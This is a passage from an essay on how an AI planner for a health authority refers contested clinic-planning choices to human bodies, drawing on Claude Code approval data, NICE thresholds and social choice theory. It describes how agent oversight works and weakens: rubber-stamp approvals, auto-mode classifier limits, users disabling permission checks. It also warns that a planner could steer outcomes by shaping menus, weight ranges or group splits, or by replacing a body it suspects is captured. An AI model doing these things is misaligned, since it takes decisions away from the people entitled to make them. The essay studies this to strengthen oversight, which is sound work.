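The nurses may have held up better because each call made them work out an answer, whereas a tester could deal with a request in one click. The company's own users seem to pay more attention to bigger questions. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code submits for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some of the difference must be because a plan contains more to disagree with, but the difference still favours asking the board about a whole programme rather than having it approve each site.

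Agents also stop on their own. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used 500,000 completed turns (a turn is the work between two user messages) to classify why Claude Code stopped. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and in 11% to get approval before acting. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude did the classifying, and some of the questions may have been unnecessary. An offer of two approaches isn't always an open choice, since one may be better by the user's own standards, as Z is better than U.

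As users gain experience with the agent, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. This way of supervising works as long as users notice a problem while they can still correct it. A health authority that starts Y and asks residents about it later also needs to notice problems while it can still correct them.

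Habitual approval is harder to detect when several options are acceptable than when people review code. Reviewers should reject a dangerous command, so Anthropic could count the people who missed it. If the board approves Y for ten districts in a row, nobody can tell from the approvals whether it thought about any of them. The authority could borrow Anthropic's method by occasionally putting a dominated plan at the top of the list. If the board approves U when Z is on the same page, it isn't reading the plans. Members should know beforehand that such checks happen, and the authority would never carry out the planted plan.

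### Sorting the choices

People's attention is limited, so the authority needs a way to decide which open choices to put to them. It should consider how much time there is, how much depends on the answer, whether people can reverse the decision, and how often the same choice comes up.

Asking people is only possible when they have time to answer. Wang's self-driving car has to pick a new path at every time step, so it can't stop to ask the driver about each hard choice. He thinks the same is probably true of some uses of AI in healthcare and war. Before such a system runs, people can still decide how it weighs its aims. They have reason to, because even tiny choices about speed and distance add up to a pattern of risk for passengers, cyclists and pedestrians. Wang cites work that treats this continuous distribution of risk as the real ethical issue in autonomous driving.

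If there is time, the authority should compare the most that an answer could gain with what would be lost in getting it. Suppose only Y and T were left. T's lead over Y is largest at a town weight of 0.6, where it is one point a week. Someone sure of that weight should accept a delay of less than five weeks to get T, and someone who puts the weight below 0.55 should accept no delay. A tie-breaker is good enough here. If X and Z are also on the list, the plans differ by up to 19.6 points a week, and a referral is much easier to justify.

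If people can easily undo a step, the planner can ask about it and take it before the answer arrives. If they can't, it should wait as long as waiting is safe. Irreversible steps seem to be rare in current use of AI agents. When Anthropic had Claude rate almost a million individual actions by agents, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An authority that referred only irreversible steps to people would therefore ask few questions, but many of them would be trivial, like the one about the email. It would also fail to ask about reversible decisions that affect thousands of patients for months.

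Claude Code's auto mode already does some of this sorting. A classifier checks whether each action is irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user. But checking for danger doesn't reveal whether a choice is open, so the classifier would let both X and Y through as safe.

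Finally, if the same kind of choice keeps coming up, people will start to approve it by habit, so the authority should ask them about the rule instead of the individual cases. In Wang's organ-allocation example, software applies a fixed formula to every liver that arrives, but choosing the formula is a rare decision that affects everybody on the waiting list. Researchers simulated each candidate formula and recorded total deaths, differences in access between regions, how far the livers travelled, and how the transplants were spread across patients by severity of illness. A health service can hold a months-long public debate about which of these matters most when it revises the formula, but not while a patient with a failing liver is waiting for a decision.

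| Choice | Time available | How often it comes up | Can people reverse it? | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A car's next path | A fraction of a second | Constantly | Often not | Weights that people approved beforehand |
| Which patient gets a liver | Hours | With every donor | No | An allocation rule |
| Clinics, if only Y and T remain | Weeks | Once per programme | Partly | A tie-breaker |
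| Clinics, with X, Y, Z and T | Weeks | Once per programme | Partly | Ask, with Y running meanwhile |
| The national rule for allocating livers | Months | Rarely | Yes, for future patients | Ask |

The planner will sometimes put a choice in the wrong row, for instance because it underestimates how many patients a plan affects. The board should therefore see a list of the choices the planner didn't refer to it, and look closely at a few.

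### Batches, deadlines and silence

Grouping questions reduces the number of interruptions. If the board meets every four weeks and open choices arise at random times, each one waits two weeks on average for review. This delay does little harm when an acceptable plan is already running. Grouping also lets the board compare combinations of plans across districts, so that it doesn't choose X in one and Z in another when Y in both would be better.

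Very long batches bring back the heavy mental load and the habit of approving everything. The board could put the choices where the plans differ most first and leave minor ones to a tie-breaker. It could also group questions that involve the same trade-off, so that members think it through only once.

The board should set a deadline for every referral before the consultation starts. The limits of 27.5 and 9.1 weeks are 27.5% and 9.1% of the time remaining, so they change as time passes. After 12 weeks without an answer or a temporary plan, 88 weeks remain, and a supporter of X who recalculates will get a limit of another 24 weeks. A board that recalculates at every meeting can therefore keep approving delays that add up to more than it would have accepted at the start.

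The opposite mistake is to rule out Z in week 12 because the 9.1-week limit has passed. The limit was only a reason not to wait that long. The board can't recover the lost weeks under any plan, and Z is as good a candidate for the remaining 88 as it was on the first day.

The board also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. If the present service stays in place by default, each group will get 20 points a week less than it would under Y. The planner shouldn't treat silence as agreement with its own suggestion either, because members may have been ill or never opened the message. If silence counted as agreement and members often failed to reply, the planner would often be making the decision itself.

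The board would do better to name the fallback itself when it sets the deadline. For the clinics, the fallback could be Y, because Y improves on the present service for both groups. If nobody answered in time, the planner would apply Y as the board's standing instruction and record that it had received no answer. If it recorded Y as the board's answer, somebody might later cite that as the board's considered view.

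A known fallback gives its supporters a reason to stay silent. If a vote requires six of the nine members to be present, four who prefer the fallback can get it by staying at home. The board can make this less attractive by letting the fallback run for only, say, ten weeks and then sending the question to the elected body above it. When a step is irreversible, the fallback should be not to take it. For example, if no answer comes on whether to sell the old clinic building, the board should keep it.

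### Using one answer again

An answer is more useful if it also settles later choices. Suppose the board gives more weight to the town's welfare and so chooses X. X is the best plan only if the town's weight is above about 0.506, so the planner could narrow the range from 0.40–0.60 to 0.506–0.60. Next month the authority has to choose between two sites for an ambulance station. One gives the town ten points more than the other and the countryside ten points fewer, so it is better at any town weight above 0.5. The old range left that choice open, but the new range settles it in the town's favour. If the board had chosen Y, the range would have become 0.429–0.506 and the ambulance choice would have stayed open.

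The boundary depends on the welfare estimates. If the authority had underrated Y by one point for each group, choosing X would imply a weight above 0.519. The planner should therefore leave a margin when it narrows a range this way.

If the board chooses T, the inference fails, because T isn't the best plan at any weight. The board may still have a good reason, since T is never far behind the best plan and improves on the present service for both groups. But a program that looks for the weight with the smallest error would settle on about 0.506, where X and Y tie for first and T is third, so it would recommend a plan the board didn't choose.

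Even a choice of X may reveal nothing about weights. Wang makes this point with a traveller who books Lisbon over Barcelona. He may have already preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and formed a preference by thinking it over. The booking is the same in all three cases, so an AI trained on bookings can't distinguish them. The board's vote for X is ambiguous in the same way, and members may also have voted for X because of something the scores leave out, such as a planned railway station.

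If X and Y are on a par, a sincere commitment to X needn't imply any weight either. On Chang's account, the commitment creates a new reason for X, so it doesn't show how much a town point already counted. For example, the board might commit to building one excellent clinic that can train young doctors. That reason could matter again when the board plans a hospital, but it wouldn't help the planner decide where to put an ambulance.

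Wang doubts that public surveys could resolve these cases, because few people can reliably tell incommensurable options from equal ones. A board of nine is easier to consult, since the planner can ask members for their reasons as well as their answers. The planner can also show them which later choices a narrower range of weights would settle. If members see that their vote for the clinics would also decide the ambulance station, they may say they didn't intend that.

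A standing answer can end up covering more than the original question, as happens with permissions in Claude Code. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). Many have also written rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python without asking. Such a rule allows almost anything in practice, though the user may only have wanted to stop repeated requests to run tests. Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules this broad. The authority's planner needs a similar limit, so that an answer about clinics applies to other clinics but extends to ambulances only if the board has agreed.

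The board should reopen an old answer when the reason for it no longer holds, for example if members chose X because a new railway would bring villagers into town in 20 minutes, and the government then cancels the line. It should also be asked again when a new survey changes the range, an election changes the board, or the countryside loses in a run of decisions. If each answer has an expiry date, the board will review it even if nobody notices such changes.

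Later answers can also show that an inference was wrong. Suppose the board chooses X and then picks the ambulance site that favours the countryside. The clinic vote implied a town weight above 0.506, and the ambulance vote implies one below 0.5. The members may have changed their minds, or weights may never have explained either vote. The planner can't tell which, so it should go back to the original range of 0.40 to 0.60 and ask the board to explain its choices.

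## Choosing whom to ask

The board has answered every referral so far, but the authority could instead put the four remaining plans to a vote of all residents, to a committee of doctors and patients, or to a panel of citizens drawn by lot. Each of these bodies weighs the town against the countryside differently, so the authority's choice of whom to ask can determine which plan is chosen.

### Four bodies, several answers

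A vote of all residents lets the people who will live with the decision make it directly. But Sen objected that a ballot doesn't show how much each voter stands to gain or lose. Suppose 60% of voters live in the town and everyone backs the plan that is best for their own group. The town's plan, X, then beats every other plan by 60 to 40. X would still win if the town had only 51% of the voters, and the countryside's plan, Z, would win if the countryside had 51%.

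People who vote this way give the other group's welfare no weight. This means a town weight of 1 or 0, both of which the authority had ruled out. If the countryside had a majority and U were still on the ballot, U would win, although Z beats it at every admissible weight. So the authority would have to remove the dominated plans before the vote. Some residents will vote for what they think is fair, but the authority can't count on that. A direct vote suits choices in which everybody has about the same at stake, such as whether all clinics should open on Saturdays or on weekday evenings.

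Giving each group equal seats on a panel stops the larger group from winning automatically, but it can also introduce a new weighting of the groups. Suppose twelve members come from the town and twelve from the countryside. The two groups rank X, T, Y and Z in exactly opposite orders, so if members back their own group, every vote between two plans is tied 12 to 12. If the panel instead averages the two groups' points, Y beats X by half a point, because equal seats then amount to a town weight of 0.5. If those points are averages per resident and 60% of the district's people live in the town, each countryside resident counts one and a half times as much as each town resident.

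| How the choice is made | Town has 60% of residents | Countryside has 55% of residents |
|---|---|---|
| All residents vote for their own group | X | Z |
| An equal panel averages the points | Y | Y |
| Weights follow population | X | Y |

With 55% of residents in the countryside, a vote selects Z, even though weights proportional to population would favour Y by 60 points to 58.5. A planner that could choose between holding a vote and calling a panel would therefore often determine which plan is selected. Before anyone has seen the scores, the authority should decide which kinds of question go to a vote and which go to a panel.

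Drawing the panel by lot from all residents gives everyone the same chance of a seat. The members can spend several days on the question, and they don't face an election. But if the authority draws 25 people from a district where 60% live in the town, there is about a 15% chance that most will come from the countryside. Quotas remove that risk, but somebody has to set them, which brings back the question of weights. Residents also can't vote the members out if they dislike the result. A panel like this suits questions about values that come up rarely and aren't urgent, such as how wide the range of town weights should be.

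Elected representatives answer to voters, and Rawls gives the choice among equally just laws to a legislature for much the same reason. They can also strike bargains that a panel on clinics could not, such as choosing X and paying for a new bus service for the villages. But elections come every few years and cover every issue at once, so a representative may know little about what voters think of clinics. Representatives from closely contested seats also have a reason to favour whichever group might change its vote. Representatives are best placed to settle large choices that will leave one group worse off, especially if that group should get something in return.

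A committee of experts, perhaps with patients among them, knows the evidence and can handle many cases a year. But somebody else has to give it the right to decide, and its knowledge of medicine doesn't make it an authority on how much a town point counts. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* describes a programme for managing waiting times whose expert panels used similar reasons but never spelled them out or applied them consistently. The programme did not involve the public in its decisions, so nobody could tell whether the public would have chosen the same reasons. A committee works best on a stream of technical cases, within limits that a more representative body has set.

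### Daniels and Sabin's four conditions

Whichever body decides, some people will think it got the answer wrong. In the 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin described a process meant to be acceptable even to them, which they called accountability for reasonableness. *Accountability for reasonableness* (Daniels, 2000) argues that establishing a fair process is easier than agreeing on principles.

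This depends on distinguishing a right decision from a legitimate one. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* gives the example of a "not guilty" verdict after a fair trial, which we can accept as legitimate even if we think the defendant committed the crime. A countryside resident might likewise think choosing X was a mistake but accept that the board made the decision properly.

Daniels and Sabin hold that a process is fair if it meets four conditions. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* (Charlton, 2021) lists them as publicity, relevance, appeal and revision, and enforcement. Publicity means that the body publishes its decision and the grounds for it, so the board would have to publish the range of weights and the scores of all four plans as well as its choice of X. Relevance means that fair-minded people would agree that the grounds bear on the question. The long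 drive to a doctor is a relevant ground, but the price of the chairman's house in town is not.

Appeal and revision means that people can challenge the decision and the body can change it, for instance when villagers point out that the last bus leaves at four. Enforcement means that somebody makes sure the body meets the first three conditions. An ombudsman who could send the decision back would be enough.

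The relevance condition can stop the board from choosing X for a bad reason, but it can't settle an open choice, because there are relevant reasons for both X and Y and the condition doesn't rank them. A board that always preferred the town's reasons could meet all four conditions in every case, and the countryside would lose every time. The conditions also don't specify who should sit on the body. Any of the four bodies should meet them as a minimum, but the authority still has to choose which body to use.

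### How NICE decides within a range

England already has a body that works within an official range. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the National Health Service on which treatments to fund. Its committees compare a treatment's extra cost with the extra quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) it provides. A QALY combines length and quality of life, and one year in full health counts as one.

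The current range is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. NICE announced the increase on 1 December 2025, to apply from April 2026, and has since confirmed that the new range now applies to new technology appraisals and those already under way.

Money spent on a new drug isn't available for other patients, so the right limit would be the cost of producing a QALY in the services that the drug displaces. NICE doesn't have complete figures for all those services, so its range has no sharp cut-off, and its committees treat cost differently in different parts of the range. Below £25,000 per QALY, a committee normally bases its decision on the cost estimate and must explain any rejection. Above that, it must also consider how certain the estimate is, what benefits the estimate leaves out, and any effect on health inequalities. Above £35,000, it needs an increasingly strong case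 for the drug.

Suppose a treatment costs £9,000 more than the existing one and provides 0.3 extra QALYs, which makes £30,000 per QALY. Committees should see its net health benefit at both ends of the range, meaning the QALYs gained minus the QALYs that the money would have produced elsewhere:

$$\text{net health benefit} = \text{QALYs gained} - \frac{\text{extra cost}}{\text{value of a QALY}}.$$

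At £25,000 the result is 0.3 − 0.36, a loss of 0.06 QALYs. At £35,000 it is a gain of about 0.04. As with X and Y, whether the treatment is worth funding depends on which end of the range you take. Changing the range made this an open choice, because under the old range the treatment would have broken even at the top end and produced a net loss everywhere else.

NICE also uses something very close to a welfare weight. Its committees normally count every QALY equally, but they can multiply QALYs by 1.2 or 1.7 for people with severe conditions, depending on how much future health they stand to lose. The treatment above breaks even at £25,000 with a weight of 1.2. With 1.7, it comes out ahead at both ends of the range, so the choice is no longer open.

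NICE has publicly accepted Daniels and Sabin's conditions, and much of its procedure fits them. Committees must explain their decisions by referring to the evidence, they may consult on draft recommendations, and there is a period for appeals. But Charlton found in 2021 that NICE fell short of its own standard of transparency. She compared its 2008 statement of principles with the one that replaced it in 2020. The share of the text about procedure had grown from 15% to 45%, while the share about the grounds for decisions had dropped from 50% to 32%. NICE had also adopted rules in the meantime that favoured particular groups, such as the terminally ill, but the new statement barely mentioned or justified them. The new statement also left out the earlier material on enforcement.

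Charlton's study predates the current manual, which sets out the severity weights openly. Her point still applies to any authority that lets a committee deliberate. If similar cases keep coming up, the committee will develop rules for them, and residents need to see those rules as well as a description of the meetings.

Committees may not spread their judgements evenly across a range either. According to ABPI's *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), committees applied the lower end of the old range, or a limit below £20,000, in 56% of topics. The ABPI represents drug companies, which would like higher limits, and a committee may have good reason to be strict when the evidence is weak. But a health authority that gives its board a range of 0.4 to 0.6 should check afterwards which part the board has used.

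### Who should set the range

NICE controlled its own range until recently, when the British government took the power to set it. The dispute over this change bears directly on whom to ask about weights. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the elected government should set the range because the range determines how much of the health budget should go to innovative treatments, which is a matter of public policy. NICE still controls its other methods and judges individual treatments.

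Most of the 203 people and organisations who answered the government's consultation were unhappy with this. About 76% opposed dropping NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from a minister's direction, and 40% of the written comments on the first question raised political interference. The government went ahead anyway, arguing that NICE couldn't meaningfully consult on a decision that wasn't NICE's to make, though it could still consult on how to carry it out. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figures don't measure public opinion.

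I find the government's argument about standing fairly convincing, because the range determines how much some patients give up for others, and medical expertise can't settle that. NICE itself says it is right for the elected government to decide overall spending in a taxpayer-funded health service.

The reasons behind the increase are harder to defend on Daniels and Sabin's terms. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* reports that this was the first formal increase since NICE was created in 1999. A ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026) ties it to the trade deal. The deal may be good for the country, but a patient who loses a service so that the NHS can fund a new drug could fairly ask whether it was a relevant reason for changing what a QALY is worth. An elected body may therefore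 have the right to make a decision but make it for reasons that don't satisfy the people who lose out.

The division of labour seems worth copying for the clinics. An elected council could set the range of town weights after a public debate, and the board could choose among the plans that remain. The council should fix the range before it sees the plans.

### Votes, reasons and what discussion adds

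Once the authority has chosen a body, its members need a way to reach an answer. Political philosophers have debated a version of this problem in public reason liberalism, the view that laws need a justification that everyone bound by them has reason to accept. If people's values differ a lot, this test can allow several laws and give no ground for choosing among them.

Gerald Gaus, a leading defender of the view, thought people could gradually settle on one of the remaining rules, much as conventions form. He was wary of leaving the choice to a voting rule. Kogelmann (2017), in *Aggregating out of indeterminacy*, argues that Gaus's solution fails and that social choice theory, the study of rules for combining individual preferences, can solve the problem despite Gaus's worries. Waiting for a convention to form is not much help to the health authority, which has to sign leases for one plan.

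Part of Gaus's worry was that no voting rule is perfectly fair. He concluded, as Moen reports in *Collectivizing Public Reason*, that reasonable people will therefore disagree about which rule to use. In the clinics example, the choice of rule can change the result. Suppose four of the nine board members put the town weight high enough to favour X, three favour Y, and two favour Z. If each member votes for one favourite, X wins with four votes. But Y would beat X five to four in a head-to-head vote, since Z's supporters prefer Y to X. Y would also beat Z seven to two, and T by at least five to four.

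This case partly supports Kogelmann. If members disagree only about the town weight, majority votes between pairs of plans cannot form a cycle in which X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X. For any two plans, there is a single weight above which members prefer one plan and below which they prefer the other. The majority therefore always agrees with the member whose weight is in the middle, and that member prefers Y. Cycles become possible if members also disagree about cost or inequality. So a vote can select from an open set without being arbitrary, provided the members disagree about only one question.

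A vote may still fail to give the board a reason for its decision. Moen gives the example of three Belgian regions that all support a new common currency. The first supports it only because it would lower transaction costs, the second only because it would help control inflation, and the third only because it would lower interest rates. Yet two of the three regions reject any given reason. A board could likewise vote unanimously for Y when one member cares about treating both groups alike, another about avoiding any serious loss, and a third about the lower risk of staff shortages, and each rejects the other two reasons.

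This is awkward if the board has to publish its grounds. It also leaves the planner with nothing it can apply to the next choice. Moen considers several remedies. If the board votes on the reasons first and accepts what follows from them, it has to reject Y, the plan that everybody wants. If it votes only on the plan, it has no collective reason. The United States Supreme Court votes on the outcome and then assigns one judge to write the justification, but that judge gets more say over the reasons than the others. Requiring a large enough majority on every question prevents contradictions, but it can leave the group with no answer.

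Even a carefully designed procedure can have these problems. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure can accept any combination of consistent individual views, give each member equal weight, decide each question separately and by the same rule, and always produce a complete and consistent group view.

Moen prefers that members discuss the question, see how everyone has voted, and revise their votes until the reasons fit the decision. He argues that people who have to find shared reasons have a motive to tell the others what they know. Discussion can also bring out better options and improve the evidence. It needn't end in real agreement, since a member may go along with a reason because it is the one most colleagues can accept. Some will give respectable reasons to hide their true motives. Moen thinks this does some good, because people then look for reasons that others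 could accept, but the published reason may not be the real one.

For the clinics, it therefore makes sense to discuss first and then vote on a fixed date, under a voting rule chosen beforehand. The board may not need a close vote if discussion produces the kind of new reason that Herlitz and Sadek hope for, and a vote still settles the matter if it doesn't. A vote without discussion would be enough to choose between Y and T.

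### Asking before the planner exists

Before a planner refers a decision to people, its designers have made choices that shape their answer. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) argues that people affected by an AI system should be able to object during its design, training and deployment. The paper starts from Chang's idea that options can be on a par and that people then have to commit to one. Developers make many such commitments on other people's behalf.

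Dobbe and colleagues' main example is Rekognition, a face-recognition service that Amazon sells. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. About 40% of the members it wrongly matched were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than Amazon recommends for such a sensitive task. Dobbe and colleagues point out that the two sides were judging the system by different standards. Amazon was thinking of customers who configure a product under contract, while the ACLU was thinking of anyone the police might scan. The system was already on sale when they had this argument.

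The clinic planner could easily repeat the mistake. If its designers record welfare only for "town" and "countryside", no weight in the range can protect people who can't drive, because they live in both places and the planner doesn't treat them as a group. Asking residents about X and Y would come too late to correct that. Dobbe and colleagues would have the designers check the model with the people it affects before building it. If serious disagreement remained, not building the system should remain an option.

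For deployment, Dobbe and colleagues distinguish exit, where people can stop using a system, from voice, where they can get it changed. Patients with only one clinic within reach can't really leave, so the authority owes them a way to complain that can lead to changes. Dobbe and colleagues don't test their proposals or offer a rule for deciding whose objection wins. At the training stage, they ask mainly for agreement among the engineers, which doesn't involve asking villagers. Their argument about timing is still sound, because people can't object that a group is missing once the planner has hidden it inside an average.

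Researchers have also built systems that model people's views and combine them. In WeBuildAI, which Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2019, people connected with a Pittsburgh food charity helped design a system that matched donated food with organisations that could use it. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each compared possible deliveries to help build a model of their own priorities. For each donation, the models ranked the recipients, and the system combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it. A staff member could then choose from the highest-ranked recipients.

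This is like a standing proxy vote. It saves people from answering hundreds of questions, but the designers still had to decide how much weight to give each group's models. Discussion can also give people new reasons, which a model of their past priorities can't capture.

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine mediates group discussions. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues reported on it in a 2024 study with 5,734 participants in Britain. People in small groups wrote down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selected one. Members then criticised that statement, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

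That was a modest lead for a much faster method, which would be useful for drafting the reasons a board could publish. But the system searches for wording that people will endorse. Town and countryside members might all endorse "everyone deserves good access to a doctor" and still disagree just as much about X and Y. Its drafts also influence what the group thinks its own view is. If the authority used such a tool, it should also let members write and vote on a statement of their own.

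### When the right people can't answer

Some people who will live with the plan can't take part in choosing it, such as children, patients with advanced dementia and people who will move to the district in five years. The authority can appoint an advocate for them, who should have access to the scores and the right to appeal. But an advocate can't make a promise on behalf of future residents the way a living patient can make one for herself. I would therefore have the advocate defend a minimum level of welfare instead of picking a favourite plan. If nobody's welfare may fall below the present 40 points, X and Z are ruled out, and the board can choose between Y and T.

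In every appraisal, NICE has to account for the patients who would lose services to pay for a new drug. These patients rarely take part, and usually nobody knows who they are. The net health benefit calculation includes them by subtracting the health that the money would have produced elsewhere. This is a limited form of representation, but it gives a committee that hears a moving statement from one patient an estimate of what the others would lose.

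People can also be missing from the evidence. If poor access to care or research has weakened the evidence on health inequalities, NICE allows its committees to accept more uncertainty in it. The clinic survey needs a similar rule, because villagers without a good internet connection may not have answered it. The board shouldn't discount the countryside's scores just because few people replied.

Residents' distrust of an institution doesn't show that it has lost its right to decide. The board may have a poor reputation because of a hospital it closed ten years ago. Capture is more serious. If the company that owns the buildings for X pays for members' conferences, the board shouldn't make this decision. The authority can guard against capture by having one body set the range and another choose the plan, by publishing members' interests, and by sending appeals to somebody outside. A panel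 drawn by lot is also harder to capture, since nobody knows in advance whom to lobby.

If the planner notices that the board has chosen the landlord's preferred plan six times in a row, it should report that, but it shouldn't replace the board on its own suspicion. If it could replace any body it considered captured, it could choose who decides, which would give it much of the power to choose the plan. People should name a second body in advance, such as the elected council, and specify when a case goes to it.

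Sometimes no single body has the authority to decide for everyone affected. Suppose one health authority covers the town and another covers the countryside, and neither has the right to bind the other's residents. Alone, the town's authority would choose X and the countryside's would choose Z. Each would refuse the other's choice because it would leave its own residents worse off than they are now. So Y and T are the only plans the two authorities have much reason to agree on. They could set up a joint panel for this one decision, and both councils could adopt the result.

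If even that fails, the planner doesn't gain the right to decide just because nobody else has it. It can tell both authorities what each group loses under the deadlock compared with Y, and propose Y as a temporary plan. Until both authorities agree, each keeps the service it has.

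## Drawing up the options without deciding the outcome

Whichever body decides, its members will choose from a menu, the list of options and descriptions that the AI gives them. Six clinic plans fit on a page, but a real planner may produce thousands, too many for anyone to compare. Somebody has to shorten the list, and whoever does can leave out the plan the members would have chosen.

### A short list with a guarantee

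Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, offer a way to shorten a list and to know how much the cut could cost. They work with policies that software learns by trial and error, each of which benefits several groups to different degrees. People disagree about how much the worst-off groups should count, and a single number $p$ expresses this disagreement. If $x_i$ is the welfare of group $i$ and there are $N$ groups, the value of a policy is

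$$f(x,p) = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}.$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. Lower values of $p$ give more importance to worse-off groups. At $p = 0$ the formula becomes the geometric mean, and at $p = -\infty$ only the worst-off group matters.

A portfolio is a set of policies that contains, for every $p$ from minus infinity to 1, at least one policy worth at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the best available. If $\alpha$ is 0.9, someone who cares only about the average ($p = 1$) and someone who cares only about the worst-off group ($p = -\infty$) can each find a policy in the portfolio that is at least 90% as good as the best by their own standard.

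Their main algorithm starts at $p = -\ln N / \ln(1/\alpha)$, which is about −23.6 for twelve groups ($N = 12$) and a 90% guarantee ($\alpha = 0.9$). At this $p$, the formula's result is so close to the welfare of the worst-off group that the best policy also meets the guarantee for every lower $p$.

Next, the algorithm finds how far up the scale this policy remains good enough. A policy's value never falls as $p$ rises, so the algorithm only needs to compare the policy's value at the bottom of an interval with the best possible value at the top. If the first is at least 90% of the second, the policy is good enough throughout the interval. If not, the algorithm halves the interval and tries again. It then finds the best policy for the value of $p$ where the covered stretch ends, adds that policy to the list and repeats the process from there until it reaches 1.

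Kim and colleagues prove that the number of policies on the list grows at most in proportion to $\ln\kappa/\ln(1/\alpha)$, where $\kappa$ is the largest possible reward divided by the smallest. Adding more groups doesn't raise this limit. If rewards differ by at most a factor of ten, their proof limits the list to roughly 45 policies for a 90% guarantee ($\alpha = 0.9$).

In practice the lists were much shorter, with no more than ten policies each. Kim and colleagues tried the method on a simulated taxi serving four routes, on aid for twelve clusters of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and on a programme in India in which health workers phone women about maternal and child health. In the health programme, one policy achieved at least 92% of the best value at every $p$. A list of two guaranteed 98%, compared with about 55% for two policies picked at random.

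The main drawback is computing time, because the algorithm has to find the best policy repeatedly. A seven-policy list for the health programme took 69 such searches. Kim and colleagues also describe a faster method that starts with the two ends of the scale and keeps splitting the interval where the list seems weakest. It reached 99% with seven searches, but has no guarantee. Even the main algorithm missed its target once, when an eight-policy list for the taxi reached 87% instead of 90%. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the learning and the difficulty of finding the best policy.

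These percentages also depend on which policies were available. In all three tests, the algorithm picked from a finite set that Kim and colleagues had trained beforehand. If none of those policies put women with little schooling first, a list could guarantee 100% of the best value and still offer those women nothing.

### The compromise that drops out

Applying the idea to the clinics requires a different family of welfare functions. The formula above treats all groups alike, so swapping the town's points with the countryside's would not change a plan's value. By that formula, Y is worth 60 at every $p$ and no other plan averages more than 59.5, so Y is always the best plan. A portfolio for every $p$ would therefore contain only Y and have a perfect guarantee, but it would not resolve the authority's disagreement, which is about the town weight.

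For weighted sums, Kim and colleagues point to the convex coverage set, an existing counterpart that contains a best option for every set of weights. Their search shortcut doesn't work here because raising the town weight lowers Z's score. But with two groups, the authority only has to compare scores at the ends of the range and at the weights where plans swap ranks.

| Plans on the list | Guaranteed share of the best score | Guaranteed share of the best improvement on the present service |
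|---|---|---|
| Y | 89% | 72% |
| T | 90% | 76% |
| X and Y | 97% | 91% |
| X, Y and Z | 100% | 100% |

Y falls furthest behind at a town weight of 0.6, where it scores 60 and X scores 67.6. After X is added, the largest remaining gap is at 0.4, where Z leads Y by two points. Adding Z closes that gap. An algorithm that adds only plans that are best at some weight would produce these three lists, none of which includes T.

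Yet T alone offers a better guarantee than Y alone, and the definition of a portfolio does not exclude it. An authority that wants a single plan to do reasonably well at every weight should therefore search for one directly, using the rule of the smallest maximum shortfall, for example.

The last column of the table shows how much the percentages depend on where the scale starts. The present service gives each group 40 points. At a town weight of 0.6, Y improves on that by 20 points out of a possible 27.6, or 72%. "At least 89% of the best" and "as little as 72% of the possible improvement" describe the same plan, but a reader of the menu would probably react to them differently.

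The guarantee also covers only the overall score, not each group's score. Leaving Z off the list lowers the best overall score by at most 3%, but Z gives the countryside 90 points, while neither X nor Y gives it more than 60. Countryside residents could fairly object that the short list leaves out the plan they wanted most. The authority should therefore show the short list first and the other undominated plans on the next page.

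### Moving the range, regrouping the people

Even an author who lists every undominated plan can control the menu by choosing the range.

| Town weights | Plans that remain |
|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.60 | X, Y, Z and T |
| 0.40 to 0.54 | X, Y and Z |
| 0.45 to 0.50 | Y |
| 0.52 to 0.60 | X |
| 0.40 to 0.42 | Z |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | X, Y, Z, T and U |

Every range in the table except the last lies within the range the authority accepted. An author who wanted X could report that "a closer analysis supports town weights of 0.52 to 0.60", and X would then beat every rival. Each weight in that range would be defensible, but the author would have wrongly left out the other accepted weights. Readers couldn't detect the omission from a page that listed only the result.

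Small changes are harder to notice. Lowering the top of the range from 0.60 to 0.54 keeps every camp's favourite but removes T, which beats Y only at weights above 0.55. A board that might have settled on T as a compromise would never learn that it existed. Widening the range can also influence the choice. If the range starts at 0.30, U stays on the list as the plan that gives everything to the countryside, which makes Z look moderate.

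The choice of groups has a similar effect. Suppose the authority uses equal weights for the town and the countryside, so that Y wins. An analyst then splits the countryside into near villages and remote villages, which have the same scores, and gives all three groups equal weight. The town's share of the total weight falls from a half to a third. At that weight Z and U tie for first with 66.7 points, and Y trails with 60. Splitting the town in two instead would raise its share to two thirds, and X would win with 73. Both versions could carry the label "equal weights". (Enlarging one group's units without converting the weights, as in the earlier example of a rule that counts weights, is another way to do it.)

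Splitting a group may still be justified, since an average can hide people who do badly. But the smaller groups should share the original group's weight unless somebody has argued for giving them more.

### The order of questions

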